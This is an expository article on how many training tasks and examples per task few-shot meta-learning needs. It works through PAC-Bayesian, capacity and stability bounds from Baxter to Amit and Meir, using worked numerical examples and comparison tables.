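# How many tasks and how many examples per task few-shot meta-learning needs: PAC-Bayesian bounds and their tests

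## Learning from many small tasks, and what a guarantee must control

Few-shot learning means learning a new task from a handful of labelled examples. A system that starts from nothing rarely manages this, so most few-shot learners first train on many other small tasks and carry something over from them, such as a way of comparing images or a good set of initial weights. Researchers call this first phase meta-learning, or learning to learn. It uses n training tasks with m examples each. Since the 1990s theorists have tried to work out how large n and m must be before good results on the training tasks carry over to new ones. Many of their answers are PAC-Bayesian bounds. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the bound holds with a stated probability. The size of the bound depends on how far the data moved the learner away from a distribution fixed in advance.

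### A task with 25 labelled images

The usual test case is image classification. In a 5-way 5-shot task the learner receives five labelled images from each of five classes that it has never met, 25 in all, and must then sort further images into the same five classes. The 25 labelled images are the support set. The further images are the query set, and the learner's score is its accuracy on them. Guessing gets one in five right, so a useful learner has to have an error rate below 80%. The letter k stands for the total number of labelled examples that come with a new task. Here k = 25, and in a 5-way 1-shot task k = 5. (Many papers use the same letter for the number per class.)

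In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) trained their network on imitations of this test, on the principle that training and test conditions should match. Each training step drew a few classes, a small support set and a batch of images to classify. They also assembled miniImageNet, 60,000 colour images in 100 classes, which became a common benchmark.

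A year later, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML. It learns one set of initial network weights, θ, from which a few steps of gradient descent on a support set lead to a good classifier. Training repeats four steps.

1. Draw a small batch of tasks and compute the loss of the network with weights θ on each support set.
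2. For each task, take one or more gradient steps of size α to get adapted weights, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ).
3. Compute the loss of the adapted weights θ′ on that task's query set.
4. Change θ (the starting point, not the adapted weights) in the direction that lowers the summed query loss.

For 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet, Finn and her co-authors trained a model for 60,000 updates, with two tasks per update and 15 query images per class. They used five gradient steps per task in training and ten at test time. The model reached 63.11% accuracy on tasks built from classes held out of training, an error of about 37%. A baseline that fine-tuned an ordinary pretrained network reached 49.79%.

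Their sine-wave experiment clarifies how MAML's starting point differs from ordinary pretraining. Each task is to fit a curve with its own amplitude and phase from five points. A network pretrained on all the curves at once is given different target outputs for the same input, so it learns to predict something close to their average. After ten gradient steps on a new curve, its mean squared error was still 2.19, compared with 0.35 for MAML.

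### What n and m count

The miniImageNet run just described used 60,000 updates with two tasks each, so n = 120,000 training tasks. Each task contains 25 support and 75 query images, so k = 25 and m = 100. But 120,000 may overstate n, because all the tasks recombine images from the same 64 training classes, and n in the theory is the number of independently drawn tasks.

The theory's notion of a draw comes from *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000). Baxter assumes a task environment, which is an unknown probability distribution over tasks. The learner gets n tasks drawn independently from this distribution, then m examples drawn independently from each task. Future tasks come from the same distribution. In one of Baxter's examples, each task is to recognise a particular face, and the supply of further faces is practically endless.

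A bound covers new tasks only if they come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Vinyals and colleagues trained an image classifier without 118 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, then used its features for 5-way 1-shot tasks on those classes. Accuracy was 87.6%. When they withheld all 118 dog classes instead, accuracy on dogs was 59.8%. Some of that drop must come from dogs being hard to tell apart, but a bound for the first environment would not apply to the second.

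Pentina and Lampert (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, named the two quantities that a guarantee has to connect. The transfer risk is the expected error on a new task after the learner has adapted to it, which can't be computed because the environment is unknown. The empirical multi-task risk is the average error on the training tasks, and it can be computed directly. The generalisation gap is the transfer risk minus the empirical multi-task risk. Jose and Simeone (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, point out that if this gap is small, performance on the training tasks is a reliable estimate of performance on new ones.

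To bound the gap, Pentina and Lampert insert a third quantity between the two: the true error on the n training tasks, meaning the average error the learner would make on unlimited fresh examples of those same tasks. The gap then splits in two:

- environment-level gap = transfer risk − true error on the n training tasks
- task-level gap = true error on the n training tasks − empirical multi-task risk

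*A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning* (Rezazadeh, 2022) calls the gap due to seeing finitely many tasks the environment-level gap, and the gap due to seeing finitely many examples in each task the task-level gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner makes no errors on its training examples, would err on 22% of fresh examples from the same tasks, and errs on 30% of examples from new tasks. The task-level gap is then 22 percentage points and the environment-level gap is 8. More tasks of the same size would directly address the environment-level gap, and more examples per task would directly address the task-level gap.

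Many tasks therefore can't fully make up for having few examples per task, or the reverse. In Pentina and Lampert's bound, if the number of tasks n grows without limit while the number of examples per task m stays finite, the environment-level term vanishes but an average penalty per task can remain. Unlimited data on a fixed set of tasks still leaves uncertainty about the environment. MAML complicates the analysis because it evaluates each training task on query images not used for adaptation, and bounds that account for this appeared only in 2020 and 2021.

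### The bound for a single task

The task-level gap exists even with a single task and no transfer, and most later work builds on the PAC-Bayesian bound for that case. David McAllester proved the first version in 1999. Amit and Meir (2018) state it in a convenient form in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*.

The learner in this theory produces a distribution over predictors, the posterior Q, and predicts by drawing a predictor from Q at random. The prior P is another distribution over the same predictors, fixed before anyone looks at the task's data. (Neither name implies that Q follows from P by Bayes's rule.) Errors lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the m examples, and for every possible Q at once,

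error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + log(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ]

where the logarithm is natural. The KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of log(Q(h)/P(h)) over predictors h drawn from Q. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on predictors to which P gave little weight. Its unit with natural logarithms is the nat.

Two examples show how large a nat is. If P spreads its weight evenly over M candidate predictors and Q puts all its weight on one, the KL divergence is log M, so 2 nats correspond to picking one candidate out of about seven, and 20 nats to one out of about 485 million. If P and Q are instead Gaussians of equal width centred on two sets of network weights, the divergence is half the squared distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations. A distance of 2 standard deviations gives 2 nats, and a distance of about 6.3 gives 20.

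With m = 25 and δ = 0.05, log(m/δ) is 6.21 and the denominator is 48. A KL divergence of 20 nats gives a gap of at most √(26.21/48), about 0.74. A divergence of 2 nats gives √(8.21/48), about 0.41. The same formula at other sizes:

| Examples in the task (m) | KL = 0 nats | KL = 2 nats | KL = 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

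A good prior helps most when examples are scarce. It cuts 33 points off the bound at m = 25 and only about 4 or 5 at m = 1,000. Even if the posterior equals the prior, 25 examples guarantee only that the gap is at most 0.36, because the formula still has to allow for an unlucky sample. If the posterior diverges from the prior by about 42 nats, the bound on the gap at m = 25 reaches 1 and becomes vacuous, since no error rate exceeds 1. For neural networks, 42 nats is very little. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) describes a small network with 1,000,100 weights, each either +1 or −1. Singling out one such network from a uniform prior takes about 693,000 nats.

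The theorem assumes independent draws, but the image task only approximates this because each support set has exactly five images per class.

### Why the prior comes first, and why other tasks may supply it

One step of the proof requires P to be fixed in advance. Alquier proves a bound closely related to the one above, starting with a single predictor chosen without looking at the data. For such a predictor, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how far the training error is likely to fall below the true error. The proof averages this statement over predictors drawn from P, which gives a double average over samples and predictors, and then swaps the order of the two averages. The swap is valid because P does not depend on the sample. An identity then replaces the average under P with an average under any Q, adding a KL(Q‖P) term,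 and Markov's inequality converts the average over samples into a statement that holds with probability 1 − δ.

If P could depend on the sample, the swap would be invalid and the conclusion would not follow. For example, a learner that memorises all 25 training labels in a five-way task with random labels has a training error of zero but a true error of 80%. If the prior could be chosen after training, setting P equal to Q would make the divergence zero, and the bound would wrongly certify an error of at most 36%.

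The proof requires only that the prior P be independent of this task's examples. Separately drawn data from other tasks meet this condition, so a learner may choose P using as much of that data as it likes. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) trained the prior, the posterior and, for some bounds, even the shape of the bound on 80,000 synthetic classification tasks. They then froze everything and computed bounds on 1,024 fresh tasks. Those bounds are valid even though the training tasks shaped every part of them.

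The learner can also build the prior from some of the new task's own examples, as long as it computes the bound on the rest. If it sets aside 10 of 25 examples, 15 remain for the bound, and the floor at zero divergence rises from 0.36 to 0.45. The bound can still end up tighter if the resulting prior is good enough. Foong and colleagues got their tightest PAC-Bayesian bounds by giving 40% of each task to the prior. Learning the prior from other tasks, however, leaves all of the new task's examples for the bound.

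So far the formula has not involved n, the number of training tasks. Once we have the new task's examples and can compute the divergence, the learned prior gives a valid bound on that task, whether it was learned from three tasks or three thousand. The number of tasks matters for a stronger guarantee, made before any new task arrives, that the prior will perform well on average across the environment. The prior can fall short of this by overfitting the training tasks, and the environment-level gap measures by how much.

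### The running example

Bounds from different papers are hard to compare in the abstract, so it helps to evaluate them on one assumed case:

- n = 1,000 training tasks with m = 25 examples in each
- an average divergence of 2 nats between the prior and a task's posterior
- a divergence of 20 nats between the hyper-prior and the hyper-posterior
- zero training error, and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05)

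The hyper-prior and hyper-posterior are distributions over priors. The hyper-prior is fixed before seeing the training tasks, and the hyper-posterior is chosen afterwards. Bounds from 2014 onwards use them to account for learning the prior. Their 20 nats measure the divergence of the hyper-posterior from the hyper-prior, whereas the 20 nats in the table above measure the divergence of a single task's posterior from its prior.

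With zero training error, the bound on the gap is also the bound on the transfer risk, so the results are easy to interpret. Random guessing on a five-way task has an expected error of 0.80, so any bound below that is better than chance.

The two KL values are assumed, not measured, and are held fixed only to show how the formulas behave when n and m change. In a real training run they would change too: more examples per task would usually pull the posteriors further from the prior, and a different network or training method could change either value enormously. A bound of 0.3 on the running example therefore shows only what the formula gives for these assumed values, and is not a forecast for MAML on miniImageNet.

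The choice of formula also matters a good deal for tasks this small. For one task with 25 examples, a KL divergence of 2 nats and no training errors, the square-root bound gives 0.41. A sharper standard form, which Foong and colleagues also state, gives 0.25. The difference comes entirely from how the proof converts the same quantities into an error rate.

### Small gaps, small errors and sufficient numbers

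A small gap between the error on training tasks and the error on new ones does not mean that either error is small. A learner that ignores its support set and guesses has an error of 80% on both, so its gap is zero. Baxter makes the same point about training error and true error in ordinary learning. Whether the errors are low depends on whether the learner has good predictors available to it and, in meta-learning, on whether the tasks have enough in common for a shared prior to help. The guaranteed error is low only if both terms on the right-hand side of the bound are small.

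The learner with the better guarantee does not always have the lower error. In the experiment by Foong and colleagues, the tightest guarantees came from a plain held-out test, which used 40% of each task's data to choose a classifier and 60% to check it. Withholding data tightened the guarantee but made the classifiers worse, with roughly twice the true error of those from the PAC-Bayesian learner at the same split.

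People also often confuse a number that suffices with a number that is necessary. Solving the single-task bound for m shows that, at 2 nats, about 570 examples suffice for a gap of at most 0.1. But 100 examples might also be enough, because the bound may be loose or the task may be easier than the worst case it allows for. Showing that a number is necessary requires a lower bound, a theorem that with fewer examples or tasks every learner must do badly on some problem. Baxter's paper proves both upper and lower bounds for one family of problems, and the two bounds on examples per task have the same form.

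Foong and colleagues show a limit on the method of proof. Within a broad family that contains most of the familiar PAC-Bayesian bounds, no bound can be lower than a certain value. With 25 examples, a KL divergence of 2 nats, zero training error and 95% confidence, that value is about 0.18. A learner's true error on such a task could be 5%, but no bound in the family could guarantee an error below about 18%.

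## 1995 to 2009, the first counts of tasks and examples

Between 1995 and 2000, Jonathan Baxter published the first theorems on how many tasks and how many examples per task meta-learning needs. His bounds depend on how many different options the learner has to choose from, and they use no prior or posterior. They explain why training on many tasks can reduce the number of examples needed in each one, but the numbers they require are far too large for few-shot learning.

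### Learning a hypothesis space

In ordinary learning theory, the learner searches a fixed set of predictors, called its hypothesis space. This space should be large enough to contain a good predictor, but if it is too large, the learner needs many examples to find one. Baxter gives the learner a family of hypothesis spaces. After seeing n tasks with m examples each, the learner can pick the space whose best-fitting predictors for those tasks have the lowest average training error. On a new task, it searches only that space.

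In a neural network, each setting of the lower layers defines one such space, which contains all the classifiers the network can form by changing its last layer. Picking a space therefore means picking a set of features.

One task is not enough to learn a feature map that works for other tasks. Baxter (1995), in *Learning Internal Representations*, describes a map that outputs "yes" for every image of a handwritten 1 and "no" for everything else. With that map, one positive and one negative example are enough to learn the digit, but the map is useless for any other character.

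The main theorem of Baxter's 2000 paper holds for every hypothesis space H in the family at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

lowest error achievable with H, averaged over new tasks ≤ average training error of H on the n tasks + ε

provided that

- n ≥ max{ (256/ε²) · log(8C\*/δ), 64/ε² }
- m ≥ max{ (256/(nε²)) · log(8Cₙ/δ), 64/ε² }

C\* and Cₙ are capacities, which count the options that differ by more than a small tolerance, here ε/32. For C\*, two hypothesis spaces count as nearly the same if their lowest achievable errors differ by at most ε/32 on average over tasks. The covering number is the smallest number of representative spaces needed for every space in the family to be nearly the same as one of them, and C\* is the largest covering number over all distributions over tasks. Cₙ is the corresponding count for sets of n predictors, one per task and all from the same space. Only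 the logarithms matter, because the chance that n tasks are misleading about any one representative falls exponentially with n.

For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a log-capacity of 20 for C\*, which means about 485 million distinguishable hypothesis spaces, the theorem requires 25,600 × (20 + log(8/0.05)), or about 642,000 tasks. It also requires at least 6,400 examples per task, however many tasks there are, which brings the total to more than 4 billion labelled examples.

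A log-capacity of 20 is also very small for a neural network. Baxter's bound on the log-capacity for a feature map with b weights is 2b · log(κ/ε), where κ is a constant the paper does not specify. If κ were 1, each weight would add about 11.5 at the tolerance used here, so the bound would exceed 20 with only two weights.

### Why this is not a few-shot guarantee

Even at ε = 1, where the bound is vacuous, the theorem requires 64 examples per task. The running example has only 25 per task, and the smallest ε the theorem allows for that number is 1.6.

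Another limitation is that the left-hand side is the error of the best predictor in the chosen space, not the transfer risk, and a learner with k examples may not find that predictor. Maurer (2005) makes this objection in *Algorithmic Stability and Meta-Learning*. Baxter's separate theorem on learning the new task within the chosen space requires k ≥ (64/ε²) · log(4C/δ), where C is the capacity of that space. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 28,000 labelled examples even if C is 1, its smallest possible value.

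Loose constants don't explain all of this. The theorem uses training error to assess a hypothesis space, and measures that error on the same examples used to fit the predictors. With so few examples per task, a space rich enough to fit any labelling of 25 images has zero training error on every task, whether its features are good or useless, and adding tasks doesn't make training error any better at distinguishing the two.

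### Shared features and the a + b/n law

Baxter's more lasting result concerns tasks that share one feature map, with a small output function on top for each task. For fixed ε and δ, the number of examples per task that suffices is

m = O(a + b/n)

where O(·) means "up to a constant factor". The quantity a measures the complexity of the output functions, and O(a) examples are enough to learn a task once the right features are known. The quantity b measures the complexity of the possible feature maps. In a neural network, a and b are roughly the numbers of weights in one output function and in the feature map. Learning each task separately takes O(a + b) examples.

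Multiplying by n gives a total of na + b. The learner pays for its features once, and the n tasks split the cost. Baxter, in *Learning Model Bias*, a paper from 1995, calls the resulting saving the n-task gain, which is approximately (a + b)/(a + b/n). For an invented network with 100 output weights per task and 100,000 feature weights:

| Training tasks (n) | a + b/n | Gain over separate learning |
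|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,100 | 1 |
| 10 | 10,100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 101 | 991 |

The middle column shows only proportions, since the true counts include a large factor that depends on ε. Most of the possible reduction in examples per task comes by the time n reaches b/a, here 1,000 tasks. Beyond that, most of the examples are needed to learn each task's own output function. If the tasks share nothing (b = 0), adding tasks doesn't reduce the number of examples each one needs. If the output functions are fixed in advance (a = 0), that number falls by a factor of n.

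These figures apply to performance on the n training tasks. Baxter's theorem requires O(b) training tasks for the features to also work on new tasks, so a larger feature map needs proportionally more tasks. Learning a new task then takes O(a) examples.

Baxter also proves a lower bound of the same form for Boolean features, meaning networks whose units output only +1 or −1. If the number of examples per task, m, is below a constant times (a + b/n)/ε², then for every learning algorithm there is some set of n tasks on which, with probability at least δ, its average error exceeds the best achievable by more than ε. The proof uses the largest m for which the network family can produce every possible labelling of some n × m table of inputs. This number grows like a + b/n.

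The upper and lower bounds have the same form, but at ε = 0.01 their leading terms differ by a factor of about 830,000. The lower bound therefore supports the a + b/n pattern for examples per task, but it does not show that thousands of examples per task are necessary. Baxter found no lower bound on the number of tasks, and researchers returned to that question from 2016 onwards.

### Two early experiments

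*Learning Model Bias* includes a test on a small artificial environment. The inputs were the 385 ten-bit strings with between one and four ones. Each task was one of the 14 non-constant Boolean functions that depend only on the number of ones. Baxter trained networks with a shared feature map on n tasks with m examples each, varying n from 1 to 21 and m from 1 to 171.

In two independent sets of runs, the number of examples needed per task fell as the number of tasks, n, grew. The learned features also improved. A network trained on one task with 131 examples made no errors on that task, but its features did not separate strings with two, three and four ones from each other, because the task did not require it. With 5 tasks and 31 examples each, the features separated these groups loosely, and with 13 tasks, they separated them perfectly.

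This agrees with the theory, although the environment was tiny. Thirteen random draws from 14 functions include about nine different ones on average, so many of the "new" tasks would not have been new. The features also only had to distinguish four groups of inputs.

The second experiment was much closer to a real application. Baxter's PhD thesis, *Learning Internal Representations*, had suggested teaching a character recogniser kanji, hiragana and Arabic letters along with the Roman alphabet, so that it would need fewer examples of each. In *The Canonical Distortion Measure in Feature Space and 1-NN Classification* (1998), Baxter and Bartlett used 90,918 printed images of 3,018 Japanese characters. They trained a network to recognise 400 of the characters, then measured how alike two images were by their distance in the network's feature space. Each test image got the label of the nearest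 training image.

When the classifier had to distinguish all 3,018 characters, including about 2,600 that the network had never learned to distinguish, its error was 7.5%, compared with 4.8% for a hand-designed system on the same data. The feature map had several hundred thousand weights, so a theorem that requires O(b) tasks would require at least that many, yet 400 had been enough. Baxter took this as evidence that the bound on n may be very weak. He suspected that the proof was the cause, because its task count does not depend on how simple the output functions are.

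However, the training data included images of the other 2,600 characters, all under the single label "none of the 400". The nearest-neighbour step also had about 27 labelled images per character to compare against. The result shows that features from 400 tasks can transfer to thousands of related ones, but the experiment did not test learning from one or five examples of something new.

Baxter and Bartlett also proved that the number of tasks needed to learn such a distance does not depend on the size of the network, which affects only the number of images needed. For yes-or-no tasks with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their formula gives about 14,000 tasks. The ideal distance between two images is the probability that a random task labels them differently, and averaging over tasks estimates that probability for any given pair. Their theorem assumes that every image has a label for every task, which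 suits character recognition but few other settings. It bounds the error in the distance, but a small error there does not always mean accurate classification.

### Stability in place of capacity

Maurer's 2005 paper bounds the transfer risk itself, without counting hypothesis spaces, for new tasks with as many examples as the training tasks (k = m). Its main tool is algorithmic stability, which Bousquet and Elisseeff had used in *Stability and Generalization* (2002) to derive bounds for single tasks. A learning algorithm is uniformly β-stable if deleting any one training example changes its loss on any data point by at most β. Ridge regression, which fits a linear function while penalising large weights with strength λ, is stable with β = 2/(λm). Nearest-neighbour classification is not stable in this sense, because deleting one example can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

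Meta-learning needs stability at two levels. Let β be the stability of the learned algorithm when one example of a task is deleted. Let β′ be the most that deleting one whole training task can change the learned algorithm's average training error on any task's sample. If losses lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

transfer risk ≤ average training error + 2β′ + (4nβ′ + M) · √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) + 2β

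In Maurer's main application, β′ shrinks like 1/n and β like 1/m, so the part of the bound that depends on tasks shrinks like 1/√n and the part that depends on examples shrinks like 1/m. The bound doesn't require a minimum m, whereas Baxter's requires 64/ε².

The 1/m is surprising, because the single-task bounds seen so far shrink like 1/√m. A single-task bound has to allow for an unlucky sample, whereas the transfer risk averages over all samples from a new task, so good and bad luck cancel out. The proof takes three short steps:

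1. By stability, the expected error after training on m examples is at most β above the expected error after training on m − 1.
2. The expected error after m − 1 examples equals the expected leave-one-out error, obtained by training on all but one example, testing on the one left out, and averaging over the choices.
3. By stability again, the leave-one-out error is on average at most β above the training error.

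Maurer applied the theorem to a method that first fits a regression function to each training task. For a new task, it runs ridge regression with the outputs of those n functions as extra features, just as one might describe an unfamiliar Greek letter as a lot like an "a" and a little like an "x". In the running example (n = 1,000, m = 25, 95% confidence), with λ = 1 and equal weight on the original and extra features, the bound on the gap is 0.51, of which about 0.35 comes from the number of tasks and 0.16 from the number of examples.

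That looks far better than Baxter's numbers, but λ = 1 is a heavy penalty. It pulls every fit at least halfway towards zero, so the training error is at least a quarter of the mean squared target. With λ = 0.1 the fit can be much closer, but the bound rises to 5.1. That is too high to show that the algorithm beats always predicting zero, which has a squared error of at most 1. An algorithm that adapts strongly to 25 examples tends to be sensitive to each of them, so stability is hard to get in few-shot learning. *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* (2021) later combined stability within tasks with a PAC-Bayesian bound across tasks.

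A simpler result in Maurer's paper comes closer to a few-shot guarantee. It covers a meta-learner that chooses among K algorithms fixed in advance, picking the one with the lowest average leave-one-out error on n training tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen algorithm's expected error on a new task with m − 1 examples is at most that average plus √(log(K/δ)/(2n)). The added term does not depend on the number of examples per task, because each algorithm is scored only on examples it did not train on. With K = 485 million and n = 1,000, the term is 0.11, even for tasks with 25 examples. Maurer adds that splitting each task into training and test parts would give a similar guarantee. Later few-shot learners use a similar split, into support and query sets.

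The obstacle is the size of K, which counts every candidate, including those that no sensible training run would reach. For Alquier's network of two-valued weights, log K is about 693,000, and the added term at n = 1,000 becomes 18.6. Baxter's *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (1998) had also described a model that weights the candidates instead of counting them. The learner updates a hyper-prior by Bayes's rule on the training tasks and uses the result as its prior for a new task. As n and m grow, the information needed to learn each task falls to the minimum possible for the environment. But the analysis assumes that the true distribution over tasks is among the priors the learner considers, which PAC-Bayesian bounds do not require.

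## 2014 to 2018, bounds built on a learned prior

In 2014, Pentina and Lampert proved the first PAC-Bayesian bound on the transfer risk, using a distribution over priors as Baxter's 1998 model does. In 2018, Amit and Meir changed the proof in two ways. One change made the bound a workable training objective for neural networks. The other means that extra training tasks barely improve the bound when each task has few examples, as in few-shot learning.

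### A distribution over priors

A prior learned from old tasks is independent of a new task's examples but not of the old tasks' examples, and a meta-learner can measure how well a prior works only on the old tasks. Suppose the learner finds, for each of 1,000 training tasks, a predictor that has memorised that task's 25 labels, and then chooses the prior that spreads its weight evenly over these 1,000 predictors. Every training error is zero and every posterior is only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the prior, but the prior is useless for the next task.

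Pentina and Lampert treat the prior as a random variable, just as single-task theory treats the predictor. The learner fixes a distribution over priors, the hyper-prior, before seeing any task, and replaces it with the hyper-posterior after seeing the n training tasks. For a new task, the learner draws a prior P from the hyper-posterior and passes it, with the task's examples S, to a fixed learning algorithm, which returns the task's posterior, Q(S, P). The transfer risk now also averages over the draw of the prior.

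In a simple case, the predictors are linear classifiers and each prior is a Gaussian centred on some weight vector. The hyper-prior is a distribution over that centre before any data arrive, and the hyper-posterior is the updated distribution after n tasks.

Two divergences now measure how much the data influenced the learner:

- D is the KL divergence of the hyper-posterior from the hyper-prior (20 nats in the running example).
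- d is the KL divergence of a task's posterior from the prior, averaged over the training tasks and over priors drawn from the hyper-posterior (2 nats in the running example).

The memorising prior has a small d, but its D is very large because a hyper-prior fixed in advance could have given only a tiny weight to a prior built around those particular 1,000 training sets.

### The 2014 theorem and its proof

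With m examples in every training task, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every hyper-posterior at once,

transfer risk ≤ empirical multi-task risk + (D + log(2/δ) + 1/8)/√n + (d + D/n + log(2/δ)/n + 1/8)/√m

If the tasks differ in size, m is the harmonic mean of the sizes, which depends mostly on the smallest tasks. When half the tasks have 5 examples and half have 995, the harmonic mean is about 10.

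The learner can compute the right-hand side from the training data, so it can search for the hyper-posterior that makes the bound smallest. The guarantee still holds for that hyper-posterior because it holds for all hyper-posteriors at once.

The proof goes through the true error on the n training tasks, which Pentina and Lampert call the expected multi-task risk. It uses one general inequality twice. Take N independent observations and a set of candidates, where each candidate has a loss between 0 and 1 on each observation. Fix a reference distribution over the candidates and a number λ > 0 in advance. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every other distribution over the candidates,

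true average loss ≤ observed average loss + (KL + log(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8N)

where KL is the divergence of that distribution from the reference. The proof follows the same steps as for a single task, with the reference distribution in the role of the prior. The two applications differ in what counts as an observation and as a candidate.

1. For the environment-level gap, the observations are the n training tasks and the candidates are priors. The loss of a prior on a task is the true error of the learner that starts from it. The divergence is D, and Pentina and Lampert set λ = √n.
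2. For the task-level gap, the observations are all nm labelled examples pooled together. A candidate is a bundle of one prior and n predictors, one for each task. The reference distribution draws a prior from the hyper-prior and then draws all n predictors from that prior. The learner's distribution draws a prior from the hyper-posterior and then draws each predictor from its own task's posterior. The divergence is D + nd, and λ = n√m.
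3. Each inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ/2, so by a union bound both hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding them gives the theorem.

Pooling the examples keeps the per-task penalty for learning the prior small. D appears only once for the whole pool, and dividing it by n gives each task's share, which is 0.02 nats in the running example.

### The two limits

On the running example (n = 1,000, m = 25, 95% confidence), the environment-level part of the 2014 bound is 0.75 and the task-level part is 0.43. The total is 1.18, so the bound is vacuous.

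If the number of tasks grows without limit while m stays at 25, the environment-level part vanishes and the bound falls to (2 + 1/8)/5, or about 0.43. If the examples per task grow without limit while n stays at 1,000, the task-level part vanishes and 0.75 remains. Pentina and Lampert conclude that n and m must both be large to guarantee that the empirical multi-task risk approaches the transfer risk. The divergences must also not grow too quickly, since a d that grew as fast as √m would cancel the benefit of the extra examples.

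Most of the 0.75 comes from setting λ to √n. With D = 20 and n = 1,000, √n is only about 32, while the best λ would be about 435 and would give 0.11. The proof requires λ to be fixed before the data arrive, but the best λ depends on D, which the learner finds out only afterwards.

### Two algorithms from the bound

Pentina and Lampert reported no numerical values for the bound. They used it to derive two learning algorithms, both for linear predictors.

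The first, PL-G, assumes that the weight vectors of different tasks are small variations on a common vector. The prior is a Gaussian around a centre, and the learner for each task is ridge regression that penalises distance from this centre instead of from zero. Minimising the bound means choosing the centre with the smallest sum of the training error, a penalty on the centre's distance from zero (from D) and a penalty on the distance between each task's weights and the centre (from d). The penalty from D is inversely proportional to the variance of the hyper-prior, so a wide hyper-prior lets the centre move further from zero for the same data.

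PL-L assumes instead that the weight vectors may differ a lot but lie in a common low-dimensional subspace. Its hyper-prior treats all subspaces of a given dimension as equally likely, and its hyper-posterior concentrates around one of them by a fixed amount. D is therefore the same whichever subspace the learner picks. A subspace is good if all the training tasks have low error with small weights in it.

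They tested the algorithms on three datasets:

- Land mines: 14,820 radar measurements from 29 regions, where each region is a task and the label separates mines from clutter.
- London schools: exam scores of 15,362 students at 139 schools, where each school is a regression task.
- Animals: 49 tasks, each to tell collies from one other kind of animal, with about 20 images of each. At m ≈ 40, these are the closest to few-shot learning.

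In each of 100 repetitions, they held out 9 regions, 39 schools or 9 animal tasks, trained on varying numbers of the remaining tasks, and measured performance on the held-out ones. Given enough training tasks, both algorithms outperformed ridge regression without transfer (PL-L was too slow to run on the animal images). Both did about as well as existing methods, including one that centres the regression on the average of the earlier weight vectors. The number of tasks PL-G needed depended on the hyper-prior variance, which the user sets before seeing any tasks. With a variance of 1, PL-G needed many tasks to find a reliable centre, whereas with a variance of 10 it improved faster and matched or slightly beat the averaging method.

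A guarantee for these algorithms also needs an extra factor of 2. The theorem covers a learner that draws its predictor at random, but a practical classifier would use the central weight vector, whose error can be up to twice as high. On two-class tasks, the bound must therefore be below 0.25 to guarantee better accuracy than guessing.

### What Amit and Meir changed

Amit and Meir's theorem has the same ingredients. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every hyper-posterior at once,

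transfer risk ≤ empirical multi-task risk + √[ (D + log(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ] + average over training tasks of √[ (D + dᵢ + log(2nm/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ]

where dᵢ is the average divergence for task i.

The square roots come from McAllester's single-task bound, which replaces the inequality with a fixed λ. The result is close to what a well-chosen λ would give, but with a slightly larger logarithm. On the running example, this change cuts the environment-level part from 0.75 to 0.12.

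Their other change is in the task-level step, where they apply McAllester's bound to each training task separately instead of pooling all nm examples. Each task then enters the bound with its own number of examples instead of through the harmonic mean. The candidates are now pairs of one prior and one predictor, so the divergence for task i is D + dᵢ. For all n bounds to hold together, each may fail with probability at most δ/(2n), which puts n inside the logarithm.

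These two consequences loosen the bound considerably when m is small. In the running example, the numerator of the task-level term is 35.8 nats, of which 20 come from D, 13.8 from the logarithm and only 2 from the task's own posterior. Dividing by 48 and taking the square root gives 0.86, twice the 0.43 of the 2014 bound. The total is 0.99, which is worse than the 0.80 error of guessing among five classes.

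In the single-task bound, for a task with 25 examples and a prior fixed in advance, the numerator is the divergence plus log(m/δ). The 2018 bound adds D and log(2n), which total 27.6 nats at n = 1,000. Learning a prior therefore improves the task-level term only if the average posterior is at least 27.6 nats closer to the learned prior than to a fixed one. This is easy for a large network, whose posteriors may be thousands of nats from any fixed prior, but hard with 25 examples, because a divergence of about 42 nats already makes the single-task bound vacuous.

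### Adding tasks under the two bounds

Because D and log n sit inside a term that only m divides, extra tasks can't shrink it. Holding the divergences fixed at 20 and 2 nats with m = 25, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Training tasks (n) | 2014, task-level part | 2014, total | 2018, task-level part | 2018, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 | 2.85 | 0.84 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
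| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 100,000 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Amit and Meir's 2018 bound is tighter than the older one, as they say, but only up to about 2,000 tasks. It reaches its minimum of 0.93 at around 30,000 tasks and then rises, because each doubling of the number of tasks adds 0.7 nats to every task's numerator. The rise is an artefact of the union bound, since more tasks do not make learning harder.

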